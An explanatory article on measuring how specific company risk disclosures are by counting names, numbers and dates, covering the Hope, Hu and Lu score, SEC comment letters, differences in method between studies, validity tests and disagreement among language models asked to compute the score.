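# Measuring the specificity of disclosures by counting names, numbers and dates

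## What problem are specificity scores meant to solve?

A specificity score is the number of specific names and quantities in a text divided by its number of words. The count includes names of people, organisations and places, as well as sums of money, percentages, dates and times. The accounting researchers Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) introduced the score in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* to grade the risk warnings that companies listed on US stock exchanges publish every year. Practitioners and regulators had long complained that these warnings were boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in almost any company's document. The score measures how specific the wording is, and a computer can calculate it for thousands of documents.

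Eagle Materials, a Texas producer of cement and gypsum wallboard, described the risk to its pension fund in a single 23-word sentence in its annual report for the year to March 2009 (Eagle Materials, *Form 10-K*, 2009). Eagle wrote that the economic environment could reduce the fair value of the pension assets, and that the pension trusts might then need more money. In February 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, objected. Its reviewer, accounting branch chief Rufus Decker, wrote that the risk as described was "too broad and generic" and that it was hard to see why it would be unique to Eagle (SEC, 2010). He asked the company to explain, with figures where possible, how the economy might affect the value of its pension assets.

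Nothing in Eagle's sentence was false, but in the spring of 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis, nearly any company with a pension fund could have printed it word for word. A shareholder who read it learned that Eagle had such a fund and very little else. The sentence left out how large the fund was, how much it had lost, and how much Eagle expected to pay in.

Eagle Materials (2010) replied a month later that, if the risk was still pertinent, future reports would show "in a more direct and specific manner" how it affected the business. In the next annual report, Eagle Materials' *Form 10-K* (2010), the passage grew from 23 words to 110. Its first sentence is the old one with two words changed. Three new sentences explain that actuaries work out pension costs from management's assumptions, and that economic conditions could affect those assumptions. The new passage is a little more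 informative, but it still contains no name, amount or calendar date, and any other company with a pension plan could have used it. The magazine CFO reported on the exchange in August 2010 and presented the longer passage as Eagle's way of doing better next time.

Eagle was able to give exact figures. In another comment in the same letter, the SEC asked about the covenants in Eagle's bank loan, the conditions that a borrower must meet to avoid default. Eagle answered that its debt could be at most 3.5 times its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, that its earnings before interest and taxes had to be at least 2.5 times its interest expense, and that it could pay up to $50 million a year in cash dividends if this caused no default. The risk factors in both annual reports mention only "certain financial ratios and tests". Readers need the actual limits, such as 3.5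 for debt, to check Eagle's accounts against the covenants.

### The 10-K and its risk factors

Eagle's annual report is a 10-K, the form US listed companies file with the SEC each year. It covers the company's business, property, lawsuits and finances, and Item 1A lists its risk factors. Kellogg Insight's *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face*, a business-school article about the work of Hope and colleagues, describes Item 1A as open-ended, with companies given broad latitude over how much detail to include.

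Such warnings are older than Item 1A. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, SEC guidance of 1964 advised sellers of "speculative" securities to summarise the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs" in the prospectus, the document that describes new securities to buyers. In 1982 the SEC turned this advice into a requirement for all offerings, Item 503 of Regulation S-K, but the requirement did not apply to annual reports.

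The SEC extended the risk-factor requirement to the 10-K in *Securities Offering Reform* (2005), which appeared in the Federal Register on 3 August and took effect on 1 December. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2005), the 10-K would need the same risk factors as a prospectus, except for information about a particular offering. Companies had to describe "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Hope and colleagues point out that the section is compulsory but requires only a qualitative description, so a company can comply without giving any figures.

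In Item 503(c), the SEC told companies not to present risks that apply to any issuer or any offering, but generic risks proliferated anyway, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Hope and colleagues quote a Reuters article from October 2005, about six weeks before the rule took effect, on the irony that risk factors "are almost meant not to be read". In December 2009 Meredith Cross, the official whose division reviews company filings, told a conference of accountants that risk disclosure needed fixing. Cross wanted companies to replace their "mind-numbing" risk factors with a discussion of the principal risks, CFO reported.

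Some evidence supports these complaints. CFO reports that Karen Nelson, an accounting professor at Rice University, found that risk-factor sections repeated more phrases from year to year than the discussion of risk in the part of the 10-K where managers comment on the company's results. Hope and colleagues found that risk-factor sections were on average less specific than the rest of the 10-K. In filings from 2006 to 2011, companies responded to the SEC's calls for detail by adding names and numbers to their risk factors, but they added other words faster.

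The complaint is still current. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, was a commissioner when it adopted the 2005 rule. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) summarises a February 2026 speech in which he recalled that regulators had then expected a discussion of "two or three pages". Item 1A has since become one of the longest parts of the 10-K, which Atkins blamed on fear of lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) says that without that fear, companies could focus on risks "more distinctive to their business".

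Atkins's speech conflates two faults, that the sections are too long and that they are too generic. Cutting a section in half would make it shorter but might leave it just as generic, so telling whether a text is generic requires a measure other than length.

### What ties a sentence to one company

Hope and colleagues started from the SEC's warning against risk factors that could apply to any company, and looked for the kinds of words that such text lacks. They compare "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with a sentence saying that one of a company's geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier. Thousands of companies could write the second sentence, but rather few could write the first, because it names China and Microsoft. An amount can also make a sentence more specific. Few companies could write that they had borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft, but almost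 any company could write that it had borrowed some money from a supplier. Kellogg Insight gives an example that combines names with a number. A company might write that it depends on a limited number of customers, or it might name three customers that together account for 40 percent of its sales.

A detailed disclosure can also be shown to be wrong. A warning about dependence on a few customers can hardly turn out false, but a reader may later discover that the three named customers bought 25 percent, not the share the company stated, or that one of them had already left. Hope and colleagues give this as one reason for the measure. Risk disclosures are hard to grade for accuracy because usually nobody later establishes whether they were right, but specific ones are easier to verify.

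Here, "specificity" means only how much detail a company gives about a risk it has chosen to disclose. It doesn't cover whether the company has picked the right risks, so a company that leaves its worst risk out of Item 1A can still score well on the risks it does disclose.

Names and dates are also sometimes a poor sign that a text is specific to one company. For example, a few pages before the pension passage in Eagle's 2010 report, Item 1A has several paragraphs on greenhouse gases that give the dates when the US Environmental Protection Agency issued its rules and the yearly tonnages at which they apply. A program that counts names and dates would rate these paragraphs far above the pension passage. Yet most of their content is about the agency, and a rival cement maker could have printed it unchanged. The detail helps a reader by narrowing the field from all companies to cement makers,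 but it does not distinguish Eagle from the others.

Specificity differs from the other properties researchers measure in the same documents. Length is the number of words, and Eagle's pension passage grew almost fivefold without gaining one name or amount. Readability is how hard the prose is to read, which the widely used Fog index estimates from sentence length and the share of complex words. Tone is how pessimistic or optimistic the wording is, and a company can sound very gloomy without giving a figure. Standardisation is the share of a text made of phrases that many peer companies also use, so a vague sentence in unusual wording is neither standardised nor specific.

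### From grading forecasts to counting names

Accounting researchers already had a way to grade precision, but only for forecasts. If managers predict earnings of $2.10 a share, that point forecast gets the top grade. A range, such as $2.00 to $2.20, ranks lower, as does an open-ended forecast such as "at least $2.00". A forecast made only in words, such as that next year should be good, ranks last. The scale suits forecasts but is nearly useless for Item 1A, where almost everything is in words and would get the lowest grade. Eagle's pension sentence would get the same grade as a careful account of a named supplier's troubles.

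Hope and colleagues mention Li (2006), who counted how often "risk", "uncertain" and their variants occur in a 10-K, and Kravet and Muslu (2013), who counted sentences containing words that express uncertainty. These counts measure how much a company writes about risk, so a company can raise them by adding another paragraph of boilerplate.

Named entity recognition (NER), software that finds and labels names, places, amounts and dates in text, made a different count practical. Each labelled item is called an entity. In the sentence about the China business, the software should label "China" as a place and "Microsoft" as an organisation, and nothing else. It uses the surrounding words as well as the word itself, because a fixed list of names would miss new companies and would not show whether "Washington" is a person or a place in a given sentence. Hope and colleagues used a program from Stanford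 University and counted seven kinds of entity: persons, locations, organisations, percentages, money, times and dates. In Eagle's answer about its bank loan, the $50 million would count, but the bare ratios of 3.5 and 2.5 would not, because they belong to none of the seven kinds, although they are at least as useful to an investor.

Hope and colleagues describe their study as the first to introduce a measure of how specific risk factors are. They write only that there had been few attempts to quantify the specificity of qualitative disclosure in general. The advance was largely in the number of filings that could be scored. Decker had to read Eagle's report to find the weak sentence in it, and the SEC's letter about that report contained 24 comments on topics ranging from quarry maps to executive bonuses. The main sample in the 2016 study contains 14,865 observations, each one company's filing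 for one year, which is more than any team of readers would grade by hand.

### The same difficulty in AI safety policies

Some AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. A framework may set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a stated action, such as stronger security or a delay in release. A reader of one of these policies is in much the same position as Eagle's shareholders. Any developer could promise to test its models thoroughly and respond appropriately. A numeric threshold, a named test or a deadline commits a particular developer to something that outsiders can later check. Counting such items would be a quick way to compare policies, or to notice that a new version has fewer than the old one.

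## How is a specificity score calculated?

To calculate the score, Hope and colleagues cut Item 1A out of the 10-K and run NER software over it. Before dividing by the number of words, they delete the stop words, very common words such as "the", "our" and "for":

$$\text{Specificity score} = \frac{\text{specific names and quantities in Item 1A}}{\text{words in Item 1A, without stop words}}$$

The arithmetic is simple, but the score depends on choices made at every step. Two teams that tried to use the same measure on 10-Ks published averages that differ by more than a factor of three.

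### From filing to score

The filings came from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A program removed the formatting code and searched for section titles. It treated the text between the title of Item 1A and a later "Item 2" as the risk factors, as long as there was some. This condition presumably excludes tables of contents, where the titles appear with nothing under them.

Hope and colleagues then ran version 3.2.0 of the Stanford program, which dates from June 2013. The program is a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the words of a sentence together and not one at a time. It learns from text that people have labelled by hand. From these examples it works out how strongly each clue about a word, such as a capital letter or the words beside it, points to each label, and how readily one label follows another. In a new sentence, every possible sequence of labels then has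 a total:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i \left[\, a(\text{label}_i, \text{clues}_i) + b(\text{label}_{i-1}, \text{label}_i) \,\right]$$

Here *a* is how well the clues at word *i* fit its label, and *b* is how well that label follows the one before it. The program picks the sequence of labels with the highest total. A program that labelled each word separately might label "Wall Street" as a place even when "Journal" comes next. In the sample output in the tutorial *Named Entity Recognition with Stanford NER Tagger*, the Stanford program labels all three words of "Wall Street Journal" as an organisation.

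The labels are guesses, and some are wrong. The Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford NER CRF FAQ* demonstrates this with a small model tested on the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Emma*. The model finds most of the people in the chapter but misses some, mainly because it had so little text to learn from. The ready-made models learned from far more text, but a specificity score is still an estimate of how many names and quantities a document contains. (How closely it agrees with human readers is a matter for the next section.)

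Hope and colleagues call their seven classes of entity comprehensive and say they wanted a set broad enough that the score would not simply reflect a company's business model or complexity. The Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Named Entity Recognizer (NER)* lists three ready-made English models, with three, four and seven classes. Hope and colleagues' classes are the same as those in the seven-class model, so in practice what counts as specific depends on the software's labels.

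The sentence "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has nine words and two entities, "China" and "Microsoft", so its score is 2/9, or 0.22. Removing the stop words "our", "on" and "for" leaves six words and raises the score to 0.33. The generic version, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", has no entity in the seven classes, so it scores 0 with or without stop words. Both versions of Eagle's pension passage also score 0.

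Whole documents score far lower than the China sentence because they contain long stretches with no name or figure. The average for Item 1A is 0.054, or about five specific words in every hundred. A tenth of the filings score about 0.02 or less, and another tenth score about 0.09 or more. *In Search of Meaning* (El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues, 2019), a review of computerised text analysis in accounting and finance, cites a 1991 study of a million words of financial news in which company names alone made up about 4 percent of the words. The average for risk factors is only a little higher, even though it counts all seven classes and Hope and colleagues reduced the denominator, which raises the score.

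### Counting words or counting entities

Hope and colleagues describe the numerator as the number of "specific entity names" in their introduction, but as the number of "specific words" in their list of definitions. Both counts are two for the China sentence, since each name is a single word, but "Wall Street Journal" would count as one entity or three words.

The software can supply either count. Its basic output labels each word separately, so a researcher who adds up the labelled words will count the newspaper three times. An option on the Stanford NLP Group's page prints whole entities. Some hand-labelled data sets build the distinction into their labels. In the version of OntoNotes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets, labels have the prefix B for the first word of an entity and I for any later words in it. Counting only the B labels gives the number of entities.

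Hope and colleagues use Item 1A from the December 2007 report of Williams Controls, which made components for heavy trucks and buses, as their example of a high-scoring text. One sentence names the company's five largest customers and gives each one's share of sales in three successive years, such as 17%, 16% and 18% for the Volvo Group. A hand count gives 60 words, of which 17 are stop words. The sentence contains 23 entities, made up of five organisations, 15 percentages and three dates. These take up 31 words, because "Navistar International Corporation" and "September 30, 2007" are three words each.

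| What is divided by what | China sentence | Williams Controls sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entities by all words | 2/9 = 0.22 | 23/60 = 0.38 |
| Entities by words without stop words | 2/6 = 0.33 | 23/43 = 0.53 |
| Labelled words by all words | 2/9 = 0.22 | 31/60 = 0.52 |
| Labelled words by words without stop words | 2/6 = 0.33 | 31/43 = 0.72 |

The same sentence can therefore score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.72. The highest score would be higher if the percent sign counted as a separate word, as it does in the Stanford software, which splits "17%" into "17" and "%".

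### Two averages for the 10-K

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, applied the score to 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and refer readers to Hope and colleagues for details of the method. Their average is 51.89 entities per 1,000 words, or 0.052, compared with the 0.19 that Hope and colleagues report for the 10-K.

It isn't entirely clear whether the 0.19 includes the risk factors. Hope and colleagues describe it in their text as the score of the 10-K without them, but their list of definitions gives it as the score of the 10-K report, with no exclusion. Risk factors make up roughly a sixth of a typical filing in their sample, so the whole filing would score about 0.17 if the 0.19 excludes them, and the rest of the filing would score about 0.22 if it includes them. The discrepancy matters little here, because all three figures are at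 least three times what Dyer and colleagues found.

Differences in method could account for most of the gap. Dyer and colleagues divide by all the words, including stop words. If four words in ten are stop words, a reasonable guess for English prose, then leaving them out would raise 52 per 1,000 to about 87. Dyer and colleagues also count entities in the numerator. If Hope and colleagues counted labelled words instead, and the average entity is two words long, the figure would double to about 173. That average is plausible. The tutorial sentence that mentions the *Wall Street Journal*, France and Christine Lagarde has three entities and six labelled words.

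The remaining difference is how the two teams cleaned the text. Dyer and colleagues deleted any line with fewer than 20 characters, any paragraph with fewer than 80, and any paragraph in which more than half the characters were not letters. These rules remove section headings and most tables, and a 10-K has many tables, full of dates and dollar amounts. Hope and colleagues mention no cleaning except removing formatting code. If the financial tables stayed in, they would have raised the score of the 10-K but barely changed that of Item 1A, which is nearly all prose. That would also fit the average score of 0.23 that Hope and colleagues report for the section where managers comment on the year's figures, which usually contains many tables.

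This reconstruction uses guessed inputs, so the true shares of the three causes may differ. The years the samples cover don't help explain the gap. Dyer and colleagues found that specificity declined over their period, so filings from 2006 to 2011 should score below the study's overall average, not far above it.

Because of this mismatch, comparing scores across the two studies is misleading. Both teams found that risk factors differ in specificity from the rest of the 10-K when they measured both the same way. Yet the 0.054 that Hope and colleagues found for risk factors (Item 1A) is almost identical to the 0.052 that Dyer and colleagues found for entire 10-Ks. A specificity score is meaningful only when compared with scores that use the same software, cleaning rules and denominator.

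### Variants of the score

Dyer and colleagues also measured hard information, meaning the informative numbers in a text. Following Blankespoor (2016), they counted the numbers, leaving out dates, section numbers and the like, and again divided by the total number of words. The average 10-K has 18.65 such numbers per 1,000 words.

The two measures can rank the same sentences differently. The sentence about China and Microsoft contains no number, so it scores 0 for hard information. The bare ratios in Eagle's loan covenants add nothing to a specificity score but should count as hard information. Judging by the averages, names, dates and times probably make up most of a specificity score. If the hard-information count catches every amount and percentage, these can make up at most 19 of the 52 entities per 1,000 words, which leaves at least 33 names, dates and times.

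A Japanese version of the score changes both the numerator and the denominator. In *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, Aikawa and Yoshida (2026) scored the risk sections of 1,977 listed companies over ten years. They used GiNZA, software that recognises many more kinds of entity than the seven-class Stanford model, to add products, laws and natural disasters. They count labelled words rather than entities, and divide by the number of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). In the China sentence, the content words would be the same six words that remain after removing stop words. The average score was 0.055 in the four years before a 2019 reform of Japanese disclosure rules and 0.049 in the five years from 2020.

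These numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.054 for American risk factors, because the languages, classes and denominators differ, and their closeness is a coincidence. The comparison between the two Japanese periods is more reliable because the method stayed the same. Aikawa and Yoshida also repeated it with other sets of classes, including some without products, laws and disasters, and the decline was statistically significant each time.

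Aikawa and Yoshida also report that companies kept almost the same ranking whether or not persons were counted, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Persons made up only 0.49 percent of the entities, so leaving them out was unlikely to change the ranking much. Aikawa and Yoshida describe one of their alternatives as the original four categories of Hope and colleagues, who used seven. A later study that says it follows the 2016 method may therefore be using a different one.

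### Density and raw count

All these scores are densities, so they depend on how many other words the document contains. According to El-Haj and colleagues, most accounting and finance studies that count words divide by document length so that long documents don't score high just because of their length. But this means a company can disclose more and still get a lower score. Something like this happened to American risk factor disclosures. The first two columns of figures below are averages from Hope and colleagues, and the last is their product.

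| Year | Specificity score | Words in Item 1A | Implied specific words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5.57% | 4,193 | 234 |
| 2007 | 5.55% | 4,495 | 249 |
| 2008 | 5.43% | 4,829 | 262 |
| 2009 | 5.52% | 5,447 | 301 |
| 2010 | 5.35% | 5,732 | 307 |
| 2011 | 5.22% | 6,051 | 316 |

The score fell in four of the five years after 2006, but the implied number of specific words rose in all five, by 35 percent in total, while the sections grew by 44 percent. On these figures, the average Item 1A gained 1,858 words, of which about 82 (4.4 percent) were specific, compared with 5.57 percent of the text companies started with. The counts of specific words are rough, because a product of two averages is not the same as an average count, and they are all too high if the word totals include stop words. Neither problem is likely to reverse the direction of the change.

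Whether risk disclosure became more or less specific in those years depends on the reader. An analyst who searches the file for a customer's name is better off with 316 specific words than with 234, but someone who reads Item 1A from start to finish finds slightly fewer of them per page. A company that deleted half of its boilerplate and changed nothing else would also raise its density score sharply without disclosing anything new. A raw count would stay the same, but it favours companies that write at length.

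Long sections do not always have low scores. Mining companies wrote the second-longest risk factors of the 17 industry groups in the sample, at 5,956 words on average, and also had the second-highest score, 6.4 percent. Using the raw count instead of the density, or leaving the stop words in, changes the size of the numbers, but Hope and colleagues report that their conclusions hold in both cases.

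### What the seven classes leave out

A company can be very specific in ways that the seven-class model has no label for. Two larger label sets cover some of these gaps. The Stanford NLP Group's documentation for CoreNLP, a bigger package from the same developers, lists 12 default classes. The additions are numbers, ordinals such as "third", durations, recurring times and miscellaneous names. OntoNotes 5.0 is a large hand-labelled collection of news, weblogs and broadcast conversations that many developers use to train and test NER software. EvalScope, a guide to such tests, lists 18 types in OntoNotes, including products, laws, quantities and cardinal numbers.

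| Item in a text | Stanford, seven classes | CoreNLP default | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare number, such as a debt limit of 3.5 | none | number | cardinal |
| A weight, such as a yearly tonnage | none | number | quantity |
| A product, such as Windows | none | miscellaneous, at best | product |
| A named law | none, except a year in its title | miscellaneous, at best | law |
| A named test or evaluation | none | miscellaneous, at best | none |

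Williams Controls wrote that its products had to comply with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under the seven classes, only "1966" in that title should count, as a date.

Missing product names can even push the score the wrong way. Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to grade risk disclosures from 1 to 5 and gave them made-up sentences as a guide. A sentence in which Google's main business in the United States faces fierce competition from Microsoft gets a 3. The same sentence gets a 4 once it names the products, Google Search and Bing. If the software correctly leaves the product names unlabelled, both sentences have three entities, but the more specific one is longer. Its score is 3/15, or 0.20, and the vaguer sentence scores 3/12, or 0.25. (The software might also take Bing for a company, in which case an error would improve the result.)

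The gap for products comes from the text used to train NER software. *A Corpus Study and Annotation Schema for Named Entity Recognition* (2020), which describes a new collection of text with business products labelled, notes that most research has focused on persons, organisations, locations and expressions of time. Collections with labelled products are rare. OntoNotes has a product type, but it is narrow. Emory NLP's *Named Entity Recognition*, which defines the same 18 labels, limits products to things like vehicles, weapons and foods and explicitly excludes services, so a search engine might not qualify.

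Switching to a larger label set creates another problem, because the added classes also catch vague language. The generic sentence about one of a company's segments relying on one supplier contains the word "one" twice. A program with a class for cardinal numbers should label both, which gives a score of 2/10, or 0.20. The sentence that names China and Microsoft scores 0.22, so the contrast that Hope and colleagues built the measure on would almost disappear. The date label has a similar weakness. Emory NLP defines it to cover relative dates and periods as well as calendar dates, so "in recent years" could count for as much as "September 30, 2007".

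Named tests are measured worst, because even the 18 OntoNotes types don't include them. If an AI developer committed in a safety framework to running a particular evaluation, naming that evaluation would raise the framework's score only by accident, for example if the evaluation's name contained a company's name.

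## Does the score measure specificity, and do different tools agree?

A program can label every name and amount in a text correctly and still produce a poor measure of specificity. Hope and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Stanford program came close to human performance at finding entities, but that does not show that a score based on those entities is valid. A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after, which here means that other companies could not easily have written the high-scoring texts. It is reliable if different tools or raters give the same text the same score. A word count is very reliable, because any two programs will nearly agree on it, but it would not be a valid measure of specificity.

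### A test with accounting students

Hope and colleagues tested whether the score measures specificity by comparing it with grades from their student graders. They sorted the filings into five equal bands by score and drew 19 at random from each, 95 in all. The graders were senior undergraduates and doctoral students, several of whom held professional qualifications. Each student graded the risk factors of five companies from 1 (not specific at all) to 5 (very specific). The 94 grades returned had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, and the average grade rose with every band.

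A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. Its square is 0.26, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the grades. With 94 grades, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.65, and it should probably be a little wider because each student supplied several grades.

Some of the mismatch may come from the students' grading. There were 94 grades for 95 disclosures, so it seems that only one student graded each text, and we can't tell how closely two students would have agreed. Disagreement between graders limits the correlation that any score could reach. If two students' grades had a correlation of 0.6, for example, even a perfect score could reach only 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), and 0.51 should be compared with that limit rather than with 1.

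The instructions probably pushed the correlation the other way. They correctly defined specific information as information that "cannot be applied to other firms", but in the made-up sentences illustrating the five grades, nearly every step up the scale adds a name or a percentage. The table shows the number of entities in each sentence divided by its total number of words, assuming the software doesn't label product names.

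| Grade | What the example sentence names | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0/12 = 0 |
| 2 | The United States | 1/14 = 0.07 |
| 3 | The United States, Google and Microsoft | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 4 | The same, with the products Google Search and Bing | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| 5 | The same, with the product's 30% share of profit | 4/20 = 0.20 |

A student who followed these examples would look for names and numbers, as the software does, so the examples themselves account for some of the agreement. None of them describes a company's particular situation without naming anything, so the students had no model for giving such a passage a high grade. Giving them only the definition would have been a harder test. The score separates the vague sentences from the specific ones, but because the software doesn't count product names, even the sentence with grade 5 scores lower than the one with grade 3.

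The test texts were also unusually short, at 1,200 to 2,000 words, whereas the average Item 1A in the sample had over 4,000 words in every year. In a short section, a single sentence full of names can raise both the score and a reader's impression of the section. It's unclear whether the score and readers' impressions would agree as well on a section of 6,000 words.

Hope and colleagues also cite a lawsuit as support. In September 2015, investors brought a class action against the online retailer Wayfair because its risk factor on competition did not name its competitor Overstock. The complaint suggests that some investors, or at least their lawyers, consider a competitor's name important. But this is only one case about one name, and most entities in a 10-K are probably of other kinds, such as dates.

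### What else moves the score

Hope and colleagues found almost no sign that specificity is a habit of the people who write a company's reports. If it were, a company with specific risk factors should also be specific elsewhere in the same 10-K. The score for risk factors had a correlation of 0.11 with the score for the rest of the 10-K, and 0.08 with the score for the section where managers comment on the year's results.

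This can be read in the measure's favour, because a score that only reflected how many places a company operates in or how complicated its business is should be high or low throughout the filing. Hope and colleagues also tried to predict the score from 18 characteristics of the company and its filing, such as size, debt and the length of the report, along with the industry and the year. Together, these explained only about 10 percent of the variation, so the score is not a stand-in for company size or debt.

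But random error would produce the same low correlations, and one of them looks suspicious. The managers' commentary is a large part of the 10-K, so its score should move with the score for the whole 10-K, yet that correlation is also only 0.11. Perhaps the program that cut the filings into sections often cut in the wrong place, or perhaps tables full of numbers dominate some scores and not others.

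Scores vary by industry. Utilities had the highest average score for risk factors, 7.16 percent, and retailers the lowest, 4.32 percent. The gap is nearly as large as the standard deviation for the whole sample, 3 percentage points. This is probably because utilities deal with named regulators, named plants and dated decisions on prices, while retailers' risks are more often about shoppers in general. The gap need not mean that utilities are more candid. Hope and colleagues compare companies within the same industry in their statistical tests, and anyone who ranks companies by the score should do the same.

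A low specificity score is also a weak sign of copied wording. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), which compares risk factors with the verdicts of judges and the SEC on them, measures specificity and standardised wording in the same filings. To measure standardisation, it first lists the three-word phrases that are common in an industry's risk factors. A sentence counts as standardised if it contains at least ten of these phrases, or if they make up at least a tenth of its three-word phrases. Standardisation is the share of words that fall in such sentences.

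The correlation between low specificity and standardisation was only 0.22, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The comparison measured specificity relative to each company's most similar peer, which removes habits the two companies share and may have lowered the correlation. Even so, results for one measure may not hold for the other, although researchers had used both as proxies for "boilerplate".

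### What the count picks up in real filings

Entities can be concentrated in a small part of a disclosure. By a hand count, the Item 1A of Williams Controls, the high-scoring truck-parts maker, has about 70 entities in about 1,700 words. The sentence on its five largest customers contains 23 of them, and the passages on polluted soil at its plant in Portland, Oregon, and on its foreign sales contain about 30 more. Together, these three parts contain about three-quarters of the entities in roughly a sixth of the text.

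Most of the rest is generic. The passages on suppliers, product liability and foreign laws contain no entities, and many risk factors end by warning of harm to profit margins, results or "stockholder value". Without the customer sentence, the whole section's score would fall by about 30 percent.

Dependence on five customers may well be Williams's most distinctive risk, so it makes sense for the detail to cluster there. But a single score for a document cannot show where the detail is. Another company could reach the same score with one name in every paragraph, and an investor worried about Williams's suppliers would learn nothing about them from Williams's high score. The share of risk factors that contain at least one entity would distinguish the two companies.

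The count also mismeasures specificity in some cases where the software labels everything correctly. Some entities raise the score but reveal little about the company (false positives), and some company-specific information adds nothing to the count (false negatives). The table takes examples from Williams Controls and the manufacturer Tennant, whose March 2010 filing Hope and colleagues print beside the Williams Controls text as the low-scoring example.

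| Passage | Entities | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Williams gives three year-end dates for its sales figures, in two places | 6 | When its accounting year ends |
| Williams mentions the US road-safety regulator by name three times | 3 | Little, since the regulator oversees its competitors too |
| Williams names the 1966 law on vehicle safety | 1, for the year | Little, for the same reason |
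| Williams has two pension plans, under-funded and closed to new employees | 0 | The state of its pension plans |
| Tennant's products generally cost more than its competitors' products | 0 | Why a weak economy could hurt it in particular |

Readers need the dates to understand the percentages beside them, but the dates don't distinguish Williams from other companies with the same accounting year. Repetition also adds to the count. Williams mentions China four times, and each mention counts as a new entity. The filing gives the amount Williams first set aside for cleaning up the Portland site as "$950", almost certainly in thousands of dollars. That figure counts fully toward the score, even though it could mislead a reader by a factor of a thousand.

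The false negatives are more serious because they involve the explanations that regulators ask for. Tennant gives several such explanations that add nothing to the entity count. It says that its products tend to be expensive because it invests in research, and that customers may not keep paying for them in a poor economy. A maker of cheap products could not have written this. Tennant also discloses that it buys some components from a single supplier and that it does not use derivatives to hedge against changes in the prices of steel, oil, gas and lead.

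Williams's passage on pensions gives several facts about its plans, while Eagle's sentence on the same subject is generic. Eagle's sentence scores 0, and so does Williams's passage, unless the software mistakes the abbreviated name of a pension law for an organisation.

### Seven language models with the same instructions

An NER program at least gives the same answer each time it runs on the same text. Researchers now often ask a large language model to grade company documents instead, and they usually use one model's answers as their data. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested whether the choice of model matters. They used 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of large US companies answer analysts' questions about results. They gave the managers' answers to seven models, each from a different developer, with the same instructions and no access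 to other tools.

Boustanifar and Mansouri chose small or cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, because scoring thousands of documents takes many queries and researchers working at that scale generally use affordable models.

They measured specificity in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the seven classes of Hope and colleagues, slightly altered so that durations such as "three years" also count. They asked it to count each name or figure as one item, however many words it has, and to divide the total by the number of words in the text. In the second, they gave the model the same list of classes but asked for an overall rating between 0 and 1, without counting.

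Of all 13 measures in the study, the models agreed least on the counting task, even though it has a right answer and should have produced the closest agreement. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.23 and never exceeded 0.43. The table compares the counting task with the overall rating and with sentiment, which is how positive or negative the managers sound. The last three columns split the variation in scores into differences between transcripts that the models agree on, differences in how high or low each model generally scores, and everything else.

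| Measure | Average correlation between models | Transcripts | Models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted specificity | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Overall specificity rating | 0.54 | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |

Only 4 percent of the variation in counted specificity came from differences between the texts. A company's score therefore depended far more on which model did the counting than on what its managers had said. Averaging the seven models' scores did not make the measure reliable. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking of the calls, the average scored 0.49 for counted specificity and 0.88 for the overall rating.

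Boustanifar and Mansouri traced the disagreement to both the numerator and the denominator of the score. In the same calls, OpenAI's model found a median of 12 items and Google's found a median of 100. NER software gave these texts an average score of 0.013, or about 50 specific words in a text of average length (3,900 words). The models agreed somewhat on which calls contained more items, with an average correlation of 0.43.

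The models did worse on the denominator, the total number of words. Their totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice the true number, and were almost uncorrelated across models. According to its own output, one model estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word count, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

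Counting words, which has nothing to do with specificity, therefore accounted for a large part of the failure. A sensible procedure would have the language model list the entities and an ordinary program count the words and do the division. Different models' lists would still differ in what they included as an entity. Researchers also could not use the models' confidence ratings to identify doubtful answers, because agreement across the 13 measures was no better when both models gave high ratings.

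The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether companies with higher specificity scores had higher share returns around the call. The relation was statistically significant with counts from the OpenAI or Mistral model, but not with counts from any of the other five, one of which gave a slightly negative estimate.

Newer models agree more closely and count words more accurately. When Boustanifar and Mansouri gave 250 of the calls to the September 2026 successors of the OpenAI and Google models, the correlation between the two developers' counted scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The models' word totals improved to between half the true number and the full number.

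The newer models also agree more closely with the NER score, with correlations rising from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat the NER score as roughly the right answer because the software applies the counting rule directly, so the newer models are probably counting more correctly as well as more alike. This makes their scores more reliable, but even a perfect count would give Tennant no credit for explaining its prices.

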